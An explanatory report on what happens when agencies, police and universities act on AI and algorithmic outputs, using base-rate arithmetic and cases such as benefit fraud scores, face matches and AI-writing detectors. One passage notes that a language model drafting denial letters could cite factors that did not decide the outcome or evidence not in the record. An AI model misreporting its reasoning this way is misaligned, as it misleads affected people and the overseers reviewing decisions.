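# When institutions act on AI outputs they believe are accurate: what happens to the people affected

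## What does it mean to act on an AI output that is believed to be accurate?

Tax authorities, benefits agencies, police forces, hospitals, insurers and universities use software to help make decisions about individual people. The software may rank benefit claims by the risk of fraud, compare a photograph with a database of faces, or estimate how much care a disabled person needs. Some of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples. Some of it applies an ordinary formula or compares two sets of records. Either way, someone acts on the result, often without seeing how the software produced it, and that action affects another person.

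The practice is common and growing. In the US federal government, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the number for 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The agencies classed 445 of these as "high-impact", meaning that the output is the principal basis for a decision. The count is rough because the agencies report their own uses.

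In this report, the *institution* is the body that uses an AI system to make decisions about people. An *operator* is a person in the institution who receives the system's output and acts on it. The *affected person* is the one the decision is about, who usually did not choose the system and may not know it exists.

### One claim, from data to consequence

Ruth Pell, an invented claimant, cleans a school in the mornings and receives a housing benefit that falls as her wages rise. She declares her pay every month. In April, the school's payroll office files its March return late and records two months of her wages under a single date.

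The benefits agency compares wage records from the tax authority with what claimants have declared. For April, the comparison shows Pell earning twice what she said. Nobody has lied and the total is correct, but a payment has the wrong date. The error came in with the data and is easiest to stop at this point. A rule that held back any month with two payments from one employer would catch it.

The system uses that gap and a dozen other facts about her claim to compute a risk score of 87 out of 100. This score is the *output*. An output is whatever a system returns, such as a score, match, label, sum of money or piece of text. A bad formula can make the output wrong even when the data are perfect. Suppose the developers built this formula from past investigations that mostly targeted part-time workers. The formula will then give part-time workers high scores whether or not they cheat. To discover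 this, the agency would have to compare scores with *ground truth*, the facts that show whether an output is right or wrong. Here the ground truth is whether people under-declared their income, and an investigator's past suspicion is a poor substitute for it.

The agency investigates every claim that scores above 80. That number is the *threshold*, and a score above it is a *flag*, an output that singles a person out for action. Someone chose that threshold, and if they had chosen 90, the agency would not have investigated Pell. Lowering the threshold tends to produce more *false positives*, people flagged who should not have been, and raising it tends to produce more *false negatives*, people not flagged who should have been. Two other quantities matter to anyone in Pell's position. The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that has the trait the system is meant to detect, here the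 share of all claimants who under-declare. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct.

The meaning of a score threshold depends on the system that generates the scores. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight slightly different setups. Every setup referred answers that scored below 0.99 to a human, but the share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Part of that spread may come from how the study extracted the scores, since in some setups the score could belong to a word before the final answer. An institution that copied the rule without checking this could also be relying on scores for the wrong word.

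Pell's file now reaches a caseworker with forty files to get through that day. He sees "87" and the words "probable undeclared earnings". He could telephone the school's payroll office as a *case check*, which means using independent evidence to find out whether one output is right about one person. Rereading the wage record would not count, because it contains the misdated payment. He suspends the benefit without checking. *Automation bias* may have played a part. This is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, in the human oversight provision reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

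Pell misses her rent and then receives a demand for repayment. A waiting period between the flag and the suspension would have limited the damage. The letter mentions "a discrepancy" and gives her fourteen days to respond, but it omits the month and the source of the figure, so she cannot tell what she has to disprove. If a language model drafts such letters, the stated reasons may be wrong. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that a system denying a benefit claim could cite factors that did not determine the outcome, or evidence that is not in the record.

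Even a claimant who works out what happened needs a reviewer willing to overrule the system. Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), reviewers of contested results there would say it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question them. A successful appeal should lead to *redress*, in which the institution puts the wrong right through reversal, repayment, compensation or an apology.

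### Whether it works, whether it works here, and whether it is right about her

When Ruth Pell's agency calls its system accurate, it could mean any of three things. It could mean that the system works at all, which depends on whether the available data can reveal what the system is meant to detect. It could mean that the system works for this purpose, on these people, in this setting, which is what *validation* tests. Or it could mean that the output about Pell is correct, which only a check of her case can confirm.

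NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, follows an international standard in defining validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application". It adds that the cases in an accuracy test should represent the conditions of expected use. If a fraud model performed well in tests on self-employed traders, those results would therefore give the agency very little evidence of how accurate it is for school cleaners.

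Institutions sometimes act on an AI output without checking its accuracy. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had taken English tests in place of international students. It classed 58% of 58,459 British tests as "invalid". The UK's National Audit Office, in a passage quoted by Raji and colleagues, found that the Home Office lacked the expertise to validate these results and had not yet obtained an expert opinion on the voice evidence. The Home Office began cancelling visas anyway. Experts for the two sides later estimated error rates ranging from 1% to 30%.

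Validation, when it does happen, does not establish whether the output in an individual case is correct. The eight setups in Yorke's experiment were almost equally accurate, matching the human coders' labels on between 68.2% and 70.3% of questions. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different setups, and for 17.9% the label matched the human one under some setups but not others. Accuracy gave no good reason to prefer one setup, even though the choice decided the result for those 17.9%. Checking one setup against another would not have helped much either, because on 191 questions all eight agreed with one another and disagreed with the humans. The experiment covered one model on one task, and the human labels are themselves debatable, so the percentages do not carry over to benefit claims, but the gap between a system's average accuracy and its answer in a single case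 does.

A figure can also be accurate without supporting the claim people draw from it, even if they measure it consistently, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out. If Pell's agency announced that caseworkers accept 97% of flags, that figure would measure how often caseworkers agree with the software. They might agree because the flags are right, or because forty files a day leave them little time to check.

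Article 14 of the EU's AI Act bars institutions from acting on a match from certain biometric identification systems until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The text on the European Commission's page exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The exemption covers many of the settings in which a false match can lead to someone's detention. Vagle reports in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that Angela Lipps, whom US police jailed for more than five months after a false face match, had proof that she was in another state at the time of the crime.

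### Belief and fact

Trust describes the institution, and accuracy describes the system in its setting. The two can come apart in either direction.

| | Accurate in this setting | Inaccurate in this setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Most people get the right decision. Those whom the system gets wrong face an operator who sees no reason to check. | Errors reach many people, and the institution treats their objections as excuses. |
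| **Distrusted** | Operators ignore good warnings, and people who needed help or protection may go without it. | Operators disregard the output. The system wastes money, and people depend on whatever the operators do instead. |

Institutions would like to be in the top left cell, but people still get hurt there. Suppose that Pell's agency scores 200,000 claimants and the system is right about 99 in every 100, which would be very good but would still leave 2,000 people with wrong results. The caseworkers trust the system as a whole, so they trust those 2,000 results as much as the rest, and nothing on the screen marks the difference. Greater accuracy would shrink the group, but it might also make things harder for each person left in it, since caseworkers who rarely see a mistake have little reason to expect one. To fix this, the agency needs to check only the flagged claimants, before it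 takes their money away.

"Trusted" also covers people in different states of mind. Some operators sincerely believe the output is accurate, because they have heard the accuracy figure or watched the system be right many times. Vagle argues that police officers can come to accept a tool's output as established truth in this way. Other operators have never asked whether the output is accurate, and treat the score as part of the file, like the claimant's address. The Idaho reviewers seem closer to this second group. Whole governments can be in the same position. According to Johnson (2026), in *California admits using high-risk AI*, the state's agencies reported no high-risk automated systems one year and six the next, including some that they had failed to report earlier.

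Some managers knew of doubts about a system and went ahead anyway. Raji and colleagues cite New York's transit authority, which went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Warning staff about automation bias may help people who believe an output is accurate, but it does nothing about managers who have already seen the test results.

These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. In September 2026 the inspector general who oversees the US tax service reported on five of its AI uses and found no testing documentation for four of them, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers said staff had carried out data quality checks, but a taxpayer contesting an output could not tell from the file whether they had.

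### The assumption that systems function

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that critics and regulators tend to discuss deployed AI systems as though they work, when often they do not. Debates about fairness commonly assume that a system is accurate without fairness constraints and ask what would be lost by adding them. Audits of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can identify a good employee. People who demand an explanation for a decision often assume that the decision was sound. When a product does not work, it has few benefits to weigh against its harms, and ordinary law on defective products and deceptive selling becomes easier to apply.

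To show that the assumption fails in practice, Raji and colleagues took a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had compiled. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 involving technology described as AI, machine learning or data-driven whose own failure caused the reported harm. They then tagged each case by the cause of failure and merged the tags over several rounds into four families.

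Some systems are built for impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer criminality from a person's face, and critics replied that a face holds no such information. Engineering failures happen during design and construction. The developers of the Idaho formula had to discard two-thirds of their historical records because of entry errors and nonsensical data, and they built the formula on the rest. Post-deployment failures appear once people start using a system. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches. The last type is communication failure. Amazon said that police should set its face-matching service, Rekognition, to a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it did not know it needed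 to change the setting.

The paper covers only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often deployed systems fail. It does show that they fail for very different reasons, several of which a better underlying model would not address. One of its opening examples is the Michigan unemployment system that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as fraud.

This account is from 2022, and AI systems are far more capable in 2026. The paper's example of a search model that could not handle the word "not" is outdated, as is its view that fears of losing control of AI were "extremely premature". But a system's general capability does not show whether anyone tested it for the job it is doing. A stronger model would still read Ruth Pell's wages under the wrong date, and many systems that public agencies call intelligent are simple hand-written rules that advances in AI have not changed.

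Public evidence of testing is limited. The White House budget office gave federal agencies until April 3, 2026 to put safeguards around high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, monitoring and appeals, or to stop using it. Several departments were late or silent, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about managing risk. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party rebuild of the same government data, lists testing as established for 45 of all 445 high-impact uses and in progress for 82, with no answer for the other 318. Agencies may have done tests that they did not report. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, later filled in the missing fields for its 90 deployed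 high-impact systems. The inventories therefore understate what agencies have done by an unknown amount.

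## What does a stated accuracy tell someone who has been flagged?

Suppose that Ruth Pell's agency does test its system properly and announces that the system is 95% accurate. The chance that a flagged claimant is ineligible could still be 28%, or lower, because it depends on what share of claimants are ineligible to begin with. Her caseworker may greatly overestimate that chance by assuming it is 95%.

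### From accuracy to the chance that a flag is right

An accuracy figure for a flagging system usually blends two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without the trait whom it doesn't flag. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the trait whom it flags by mistake. A tester measures these rates by counting how many people the system flags in a group whose true status she already knows. The caseworker has only a flag and wants to know Pell's true status, so he needs the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who have the trait.

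Take a million claimants, 2% of them ineligible, and a system whose sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 19,000 | 49,000 | 68,000 |
| **Not flagged** | 1,000 | 931,000 | 932,000 |
| **Total** | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system is right about 950,000 people, so the agency's announcement is true. But only 19,000 of the 68,000 flagged claimants, or 28%, are ineligible. The wrong flags outnumber the right ones because 5% of the large eligible group is more people than 95% of the small ineligible group. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide here because a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 98% of claimants.

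Bayes' formula gives the same answer without a table. In words, divide the right flags by all the flags. The right flags are the base rate times the sensitivity, and the wrong flags are the rest of the population times the false positive rate. In symbols, with D for "ineligible" and + for "flagged":

P(D | +) = P(+ | D) × P(D) / [P(+ | D) × P(D) + P(+ | not D) × P(not D)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(D | +) is the probability that a claimant is ineligible given that the claimant was flagged. For the million claimants, this probability is (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or 0.28.

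A flag like this is still useful. A flagged claimant has a 28% chance of being ineligible, compared with 2% for claimants overall, which is a good reason to check her file before those of people who weren't flagged. But for 95% of flags to be right at the same base rate, the agency would need a specificity of about 99.9%, which means wrongly flagging 1,000 people instead of 49,000.

The base rate can also change while the software stays the same. If the agency first tries the system on claims that staff already find suspicious, and 20% of those claimants are ineligible, 83% of the flags will be right. When the agency runs it on all claimants, only 28% of the flags will be right. A manager who expects the trial's accuracy to hold will trust the flags far too much.

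### Searching ten million faces

Police who search a face database compare one photograph, the *probe*, with every photograph in the *gallery*, so even a tiny error rate can produce false matches when the gallery holds millions of photographs. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the usual model. If the false match rate (FMR) is the chance that photographs of two different people match, and the gallery holds N photographs, then the expected number of false matches is N × FMR and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. With ten million photographs and an FMR of one in a million, a search should return about ten false matches, and the chance of getting none is roughly one in 22,000.

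If the culprit is in the gallery and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates, so each has about a 9% chance of being the culprit before any other evidence is considered. If he is not in the gallery, all the candidates are innocent, and the list looks much the same. If there is a 50% chance that he is in the gallery, each candidate's chance of being the culprit is about 5%. Police seldom know whether he is in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that most academic research assumes he is. The results of that research therefore cover the easier case.

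This arithmetic does not apply to every product. NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms do not treat a search as N separate comparisons, and that some keep the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. For those algorithms, a police force would need results from actual searches. The makeup of the gallery also matters. If false matches occur mainly between people of the same sex, age and origin, the groups that police photograph and search for most often will be falsely matched more often, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

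A high threshold reduces false matches, but investigators often work without one. Slides by Grother, a biometrics researcher at NIST, contrast fully automatic identification, which applies a threshold, with "investigation", which sets it at zero and returns a ranked list for a human to review. The example list has eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. Such a search always returns a top candidate, even if the person sought is not in the gallery.

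Police had a 93% match score for Robert Dillon before they arrested him. A match score measures how alike two images are. The chance that they show the same person also depends on the size of the gallery and on whether the culprit was in it. Once a vendor rescales a raw score such as 3.142 to run from 0 to 100, people can easily mistake it for a probability of guilt.

Showing the top candidate to an eyewitness does less to fix this than it might seem. Argueta, Bowyer and Dhar (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, found that larger galleries made witnesses both more likely to pick the wrong person and more confident in their choice, probably because a larger gallery contains a closer innocent lookalike. The witness and the software then make the same mistake because both respond to the same resemblance.

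### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 28% or 9% is enough to act on depends on what acting means. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, F the harm of acting against someone wrongly, and M the harm of missing a real case. If the institution acts, it does harm F with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the expected harm is pM. Acting is better when (1 − p)F is less than pM, and rearranging gives the rule:

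Act only if p > F / (F + M)

When the two harms are equal, the bar is 50%. A phone call to Pell's employer does almost no harm if she is innocent. If that harm is a ninth of the harm of missing an overpayment, the bar is 10%, and a flag with a 28% chance of being right easily clears it. If wrongly stopping her housing benefit is nine times as bad as missing an overpayment, the bar rises to 90%, and the agency should not suspend her benefit on the flag alone. The legal maxim that ten guilty people should go free rather than one innocent person suffer, read literally, sets the bar at 91%. If a wrong action is 99 times as harmful, the bar is 99%.

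The rule can also be applied in reverse, to infer how an agency weighs the two harms from how it acts. An agency that suspends people on flags that are right 28% of the time is acting as though a wrongful suspension does less than 40% as much harm as a missed case, a position few agencies would want to defend in public.

The economists Jabarian and Imas apply similar reasoning to software that detects AI-written text in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They argue that an institution should raise its threshold for flagging text when false accusations do more harm than missed cases. They suggest capping the false positive rate, for example at 0.5%, and adjusting the software to meet the cap. A cap is easy to test, but it does not determine p. If one essay in a thousand is machine-written, and a detector catches every such essay with a 0.5% false positive rate, about five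 out of six flags will be wrong.

The rule's weakness is that someone has to estimate F, the harm of acting on a false flag, and M, the harm of missing a real case, in the same units. The person making the estimate usually works for the institution, while the person flagged suffers F. An agency that counts recovered money but not evictions will set the threshold for acting too low and believe it has been careful. A low threshold can also be correct. When a missed case may be fatal and the first response is a nurse taking another look, it makes sense to act on a 5% chance.

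### AI-writing detectors in tests

Universities illustrate this well because detector companies publish their false positive rates, and because essays written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 are almost certainly human work and can be used to check those rates. A detector scores a text for signs that a language model wrote it. Suppose that students submit 20,000 essays, that AI wrote 5% of them, and that the detector has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. It correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 AI-written essays and wrongly flags 190 of the 19,000 honest ones, so about 19% of the flagged essays are honest. If AI wrote only 1% of the essays, the same detector would produce 160 correct flags and 198 wrong ones.

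Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, puts its false positive rate for whole documents below 1% when the software marks at least 20% of the text as AI-written. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* states that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". A low false positive rate cannot justify that claim without a base rate, the share of submissions that contain AI writing. Early figures gave the claim some support. K-12 Dive reported in 2023 that 9.6% of 38.5 million submissions had crossed the 20% mark, so if Turnitin's stated rate was correct, at most about a tenth of those flags were wrong. But that is an average over many schools, and in a class where nobody used AI, every flag is wrong.

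Even the company has confused the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written sentences that its software highlights, with the share of highlighted sentences that are human-written. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, its chief product officer, Chechitelli, gives a rate of about 4% for single sentences and explains it as a 4% likelihood that a highlighted sentence is human-written. In an essay that a student wrote entirely alone, that likelihood is 100%. In the same post, Chechitelli does advise instructors to treat highlights as the start of a conversation.

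In independent tests, the best detectors have wrongly flagged less human writing than their reputation would suggest. Jabarian and Imas ran four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in genres from news to restaurant reviews. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged fewer than 1% in every genre, while an older open-source detector flagged between 31% and 78%. Epoch AI tested the versions of commercial detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

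A test with no errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, and the real uncertainty is wider because the passages came from only 99 authors. On 19,000 honest essays, 0.6% would mean about 114 false accusations. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports a larger test, in which Pangram falsely flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. That result puts the plausible maximum error rate for such texts near 0.11%. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* claims a false positive rate of one in 25,000 (0.004%) for academic essays, while Turnitin reports 0.51% for its own product.

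How a university reads a detector's verdict can greatly increase false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on applicants' essays from before ChatGPT. Few of these essays received a plain "AI" verdict. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepting lower confidence from GPTZero raised its false positive rate per essay about tenfold.

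Sensitivity can also fall when new language models appear. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on abstracts that earlier models had rewritten, set them to a 1% false positive rate, and tested them on rewrites by each newer model from the same company. The detectors caught over 85% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 newer models, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Lower sensitivity also makes each flag less reliable. In the example of 20,000 essays, a detector with 3.8% sensitivity makes 38 correct flags and the same 190 wrong ones. The share of flags that are correct falls from 81% to 17%, even though the false positive rate is unchanged.

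### Thirty essays

A student may submit thirty essays over a degree. At a 1% false positive rate, the probability that an honest student gets through all of them without a false flag is 0.99^30, or 74%, so the chance of at least one false flag is 26%.

That calculation assumes the detector's errors on each essay are independent, which is doubtful because the same person writes all thirty in much the same style. In the extreme case, 1% of honest students would write in a way that always triggers the detector, and the other 99% would never be flagged. The truth lies somewhere between independence and that extreme. Nakajima and Mizuno found a similar overlap when they tested 23 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate. If the errors had been independent, at least one detector would have flagged 20.6% of the human-written abstracts. The actual figure was 11.9%, because several detectors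 flagged the same texts.

Errors can also cluster by assignment. ABC News reported that Queensland University of Technology flagged a law student and many of her classmates, who had all analysed the same legislation and quoted the same cases. ABC News did not establish that the flags were wrong, but when students all have to use the same phrases, a detector that errs on one essay may well err on the others.

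Because false flags cluster on the same students, fewer than 26% of honest students will ever face one, but those who do will face several. A second flag may show only that the student still writes the same way, but to a disciplinary panel it looks like confirmation of the first.

### Students accused

At a large university, even a small false positive rate can affect many people. Washington State University ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in the autumn of 2024. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo from the university's vice provost, estimates that at a 1% false positive rate the software wrongly flagged almost 1,485 of them. This estimate is slightly too high because it applies the rate to AI-written work as well. At Turnitin's own rate of 0.51%, it would be about 760. The university cancelled the detector in February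 2026.

The largest documented group of accusations is at Australian Catholic University, where internal documents reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) record nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. A nursing student named Madeleine waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript meanwhile read "results withheld", which she believes was one reason she did not get a graduate post. In another case, a report attributed 84% of a paramedic student's essay to AI. When the student asked for more evidence, the university sent the same essay without the report's highlighting. Integrity officers also asked students for notes and internet search histories.

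ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone. But the documents Bergin describes indicate that ACU regularly relied on the detector report alone. The university stopped using the tool in March 2025, after knowing about its problems for more than a year.

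A quarter of referrals were dismissed, but the share of flags that were false could be higher or lower. Some students whose cases were dismissed may have used AI without leaving proof, some whom the university found guilty may have been innocent, and not every referral began with the detector. Similarly, at Washington State, 33% of hearing cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had offered only a detector result, according to Davis. Nobody knows how many of those accusations were false.

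A New York court has ruled on one such accusation, against Orion Newby, a first-semester student at Adelphi University. Newsday reports that Turnitin rated his essay 100% AI-generated, while two other detectors classed it as human-written. Newby, who has learning disabilities, said that he had worked with tutors, including one from the university's own support programme. Adelphi upheld the charge, and the professor who made that decision also rejected the appeal. In court, Adelphi defended Turnitin as reliable and accurate, and said that the teacher had also relied on the essay's content and his own experience. In January 2026 the judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. His family had spent a six-figure sum.

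The 100% in Newby's case and the 84% in the paramedic student's are shares of the text that the software attributed to AI. Like a face-match score, they are not probabilities of guilt. Two favourable results from other detectors do not prove innocence either, although the judge was right that the university should have considered them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero classed as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written. When detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement does not reveal which. Drafts and a tutor's account of the work are better evidence because they do not depend on the wording of the finished essay.

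Turnitin has responded consistently to such cases. Its website warns that the detector may misidentify text and should not be the sole basis for action against a student, and a spokeswoman told Newsday that it should be one tool among several. The arithmetic supports this advice. Universities that keep the tool also argue that critics confuse a flag with an accusation. The University of Melbourne, in *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, calls it an "erroneous assumption" that high scores automatically lead to allegations.

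But an accusation can do harm well before any verdict. Melbourne's student union, UMSU, describes a student who prepared for an interrogation, but the hearing lasted about five minutes, and someone there acknowledged how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the allegation the following week. Madeleine, too, eventually won her case. The harm F in the threshold rule therefore includes the months of waiting and the withheld results, and a university should apply the rule both when deciding whether to open a case and when deciding whether to punish.

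### Other people and other labels

All of these calculations assume that the rates from the test also hold for the people the institution is assessing, which may not be true. A widely used model for predicting sepsis, for example, performed much worse in an outside test than its developer had reported. The best-known example for AI detectors is a 2023 study, summarised in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The seven detectors it tested wrongly flagged a large proportion of English-test essays by Chinese students but rarely flagged texts by native speakers. According to Chambers and Kelley's *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026), Turnitin replied that its own product showed a significant difference only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

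Chambers and Kelley tested a 2019 OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap is small, the detector is old, and nobody could confirm which posters were autistic, so the result does little more than justify testing current products.

Differences between detectors are far larger. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, comparing each text before and after professional editing. On texts written before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Changes by a human editor cut one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%, though the writers and content were the same. The study did not cover the leading commercial products, but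 a university cannot infer a free detector's accuracy from Pangram's results.

Flag rates also vary by academic field. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts published from 2013 to 2015. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Theologians may have used AI more, or the detector may err more on their prose, and the data do not distinguish between these explanations. A false positive rate measured on old abstracts is therefore not enough to establish how likely a flag on a recent theology essay is to be wrong.

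Even a detector that never made an error could not show whether a flagged author had cheated. In the same experiment, Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of existing human abstracts, and the two detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the period. Those flags are correct if they mean only that AI changed the wording. Whether the author cheated depends on what the rules allowed and whose ideas the text contains, and a detector has no information about either. When the researchers passed the AI-written versions through a program for disguising AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. A student who openly uses AI to polish her own work can therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who submits a disguised machine draft.

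Institutions often record something easy to count and treat it as the thing they care about. A hospital might train a system to predict patients' future costs and use its predictions to decide who needs care. The predictions could be excellent and still rank very sick people low, because patients who cannot get to a doctor cost little. Raji and colleagues cite a hospital system that favoured healthier patients over sicker ones, and whose misjudgements mostly affected Black and lower-income people. Testing a system against what the institution recorded cannot expose this kind of error. If Ruth Pell's agency scored its system on whether flagged claimants' declarations differed from their wage records, her flag would count as a success.

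## Why do institutions trust systems that nobody has shown to work?

Counting flags like Ruth Pell's as successes will make her agency's managers more confident in a system they have never tested. Managers can also become confident in an untested system for reasons unrelated to their own records.

### What managers go by instead of a test

Most of what a buyer knows about software comes from the company selling it. Vagle connects this to "agnotology", the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance. AI suppliers disclose so little about their data and designs that customers have to defer to the suppliers' judgement of the tools. Critics can make this worse through what Raji and colleagues call "criti-hype", criticism that relies on a seller's exaggerations. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for profiling voters, whose product was "barely better than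 chance" at giving people the right personality scores. A manager who hears both sellers and critics describe a product as powerful may not think to ask whether it works.

Sometimes the supplier has a real test result, but from another setting. The claim that a system "achieved 95% accuracy" is then true, but people tend to leave out who took part in the test when they copy the claim from the supplier's report into a board paper, and from there into the caseworkers' training slides. When Pell's caseworker hears the figure, he cannot tell that it came from a test on self-employed traders.

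A precise number can persuade people even if nobody has tested the system that produced it. If a colleague told the caseworker that Pell was "probably" cheating, the caseworker might ask why. A score of 87 looks like a measurement, but perhaps nobody has checked how many claimants with that score had under-declared. Vagle argues that developers design AI tools to reduce uncertainty by offering a single best answer, which users easily take to mean that there is nothing more to find out.

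An agency may also judge a system by the money it saves. Suppose that Pell's agency stops 1,000 claims worth £500 a month each and records a saving of £500,000 a month. If 400 of those claimants were eligible, the agency owes them £200,000 a month, but its accounts still count the full £500,000 as savings. Checks show up only as costs and delays, so agencies are tempted to cut them. The UK tax authority, for example, cut an employment check in its child benefit programme.

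When several organisations handle the same accusation, each can assume that another has tested the system behind it. *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (Williams, 2026), a High Court judgment, describes how this affected Mosaraf Hossain, a student from Bangladesh. Glyndwr University withdrew him from his degree in 2014 because the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, alleged that he had cheated in a spoken English test. The Home Office relied on the testing company ETS, which relied on voice recognition software it had never used on this exam, backed up by human listeners. Hossain had never used the test certificate in a visa application, and the university had its own English tests. He challenged the university in court and lost, because the court thought it reasonable for a university to rely on what the Home Office told it. That is a defensible view of the university's duties, but it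 left somebody else to establish whether the software was right.

### What an institution can find out after it has acted

Experience ought to correct a mistaken belief in a system, but an institution's own decisions often determine which mistakes it can discover.

To judge its flags, Pell's agency needs to know whether each one was correct. It can find out by investigating before it acts, but if it suspends the benefit first, what it records depends on what the claimant does next. Some claimants send in payslips, and the agency records the flag as an error. Others borrow money, move in with relatives or give up, and the agency closes their files without establishing the facts. Those files look the same as the files of cheats who knew they had been caught.

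Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which the decisions being evaluated prevent some outcomes from being observed. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a government that sends a student home never learns whether she would have finished her degree honestly. The agency also rarely investigates people whom the system did not flag, so it misses most false negatives. If it then trains a new version on its old files and treats every uncontested suspension as proven fraud, the new version will flag more people who resemble those who did not contest their suspensions.

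Suppose that the agency wrongly cuts off 1,000 people, that 1% of them appeal, and that all of those win. The agency sees ten errors and may count the other 990 cases as successes. If it cut off 4,000 people in total, a quarter of its decisions were wrong, but its records suggest an error rate of 0.25%. In general,

recorded errors = wrong decisions × share of wronged people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

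The agency can't work out the 1,000 wrong decisions from its ten recorded errors, because it doesn't know who was wronged and so doesn't know that only 1% of them appeal. A critic can overestimate the error rate from the same ten cases. If nobody else appealed, every appeal succeeded, which makes the system look as though it is always wrong.

Errors can go unnoticed for a long time even when the right answers are easy to look up. Burns (2026), in *Cambridge English fined £875k for incorrect results due to marking errors*, reports that software used to mark IELTS, an international English exam, made errors affecting more than 60,000 candidates between 2023 and 2025. The software compared candidates' answers with a list drawn up by experts, yet the provider detected the errors only in September 2025, during a system update. Candidates usually blame themselves for a slightly low mark and have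 no reason to complain about a slightly high one.

### Face recognition at Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid could have checked whether its face recognition system worked, because the people it flagged were in its shops. The system compared customers with a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest", mostly suspected shoplifters. A match sent an alert to an employee's phone, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. The FTC (2023), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in a December complaint that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before introducing it, during the pilot or afterwards.

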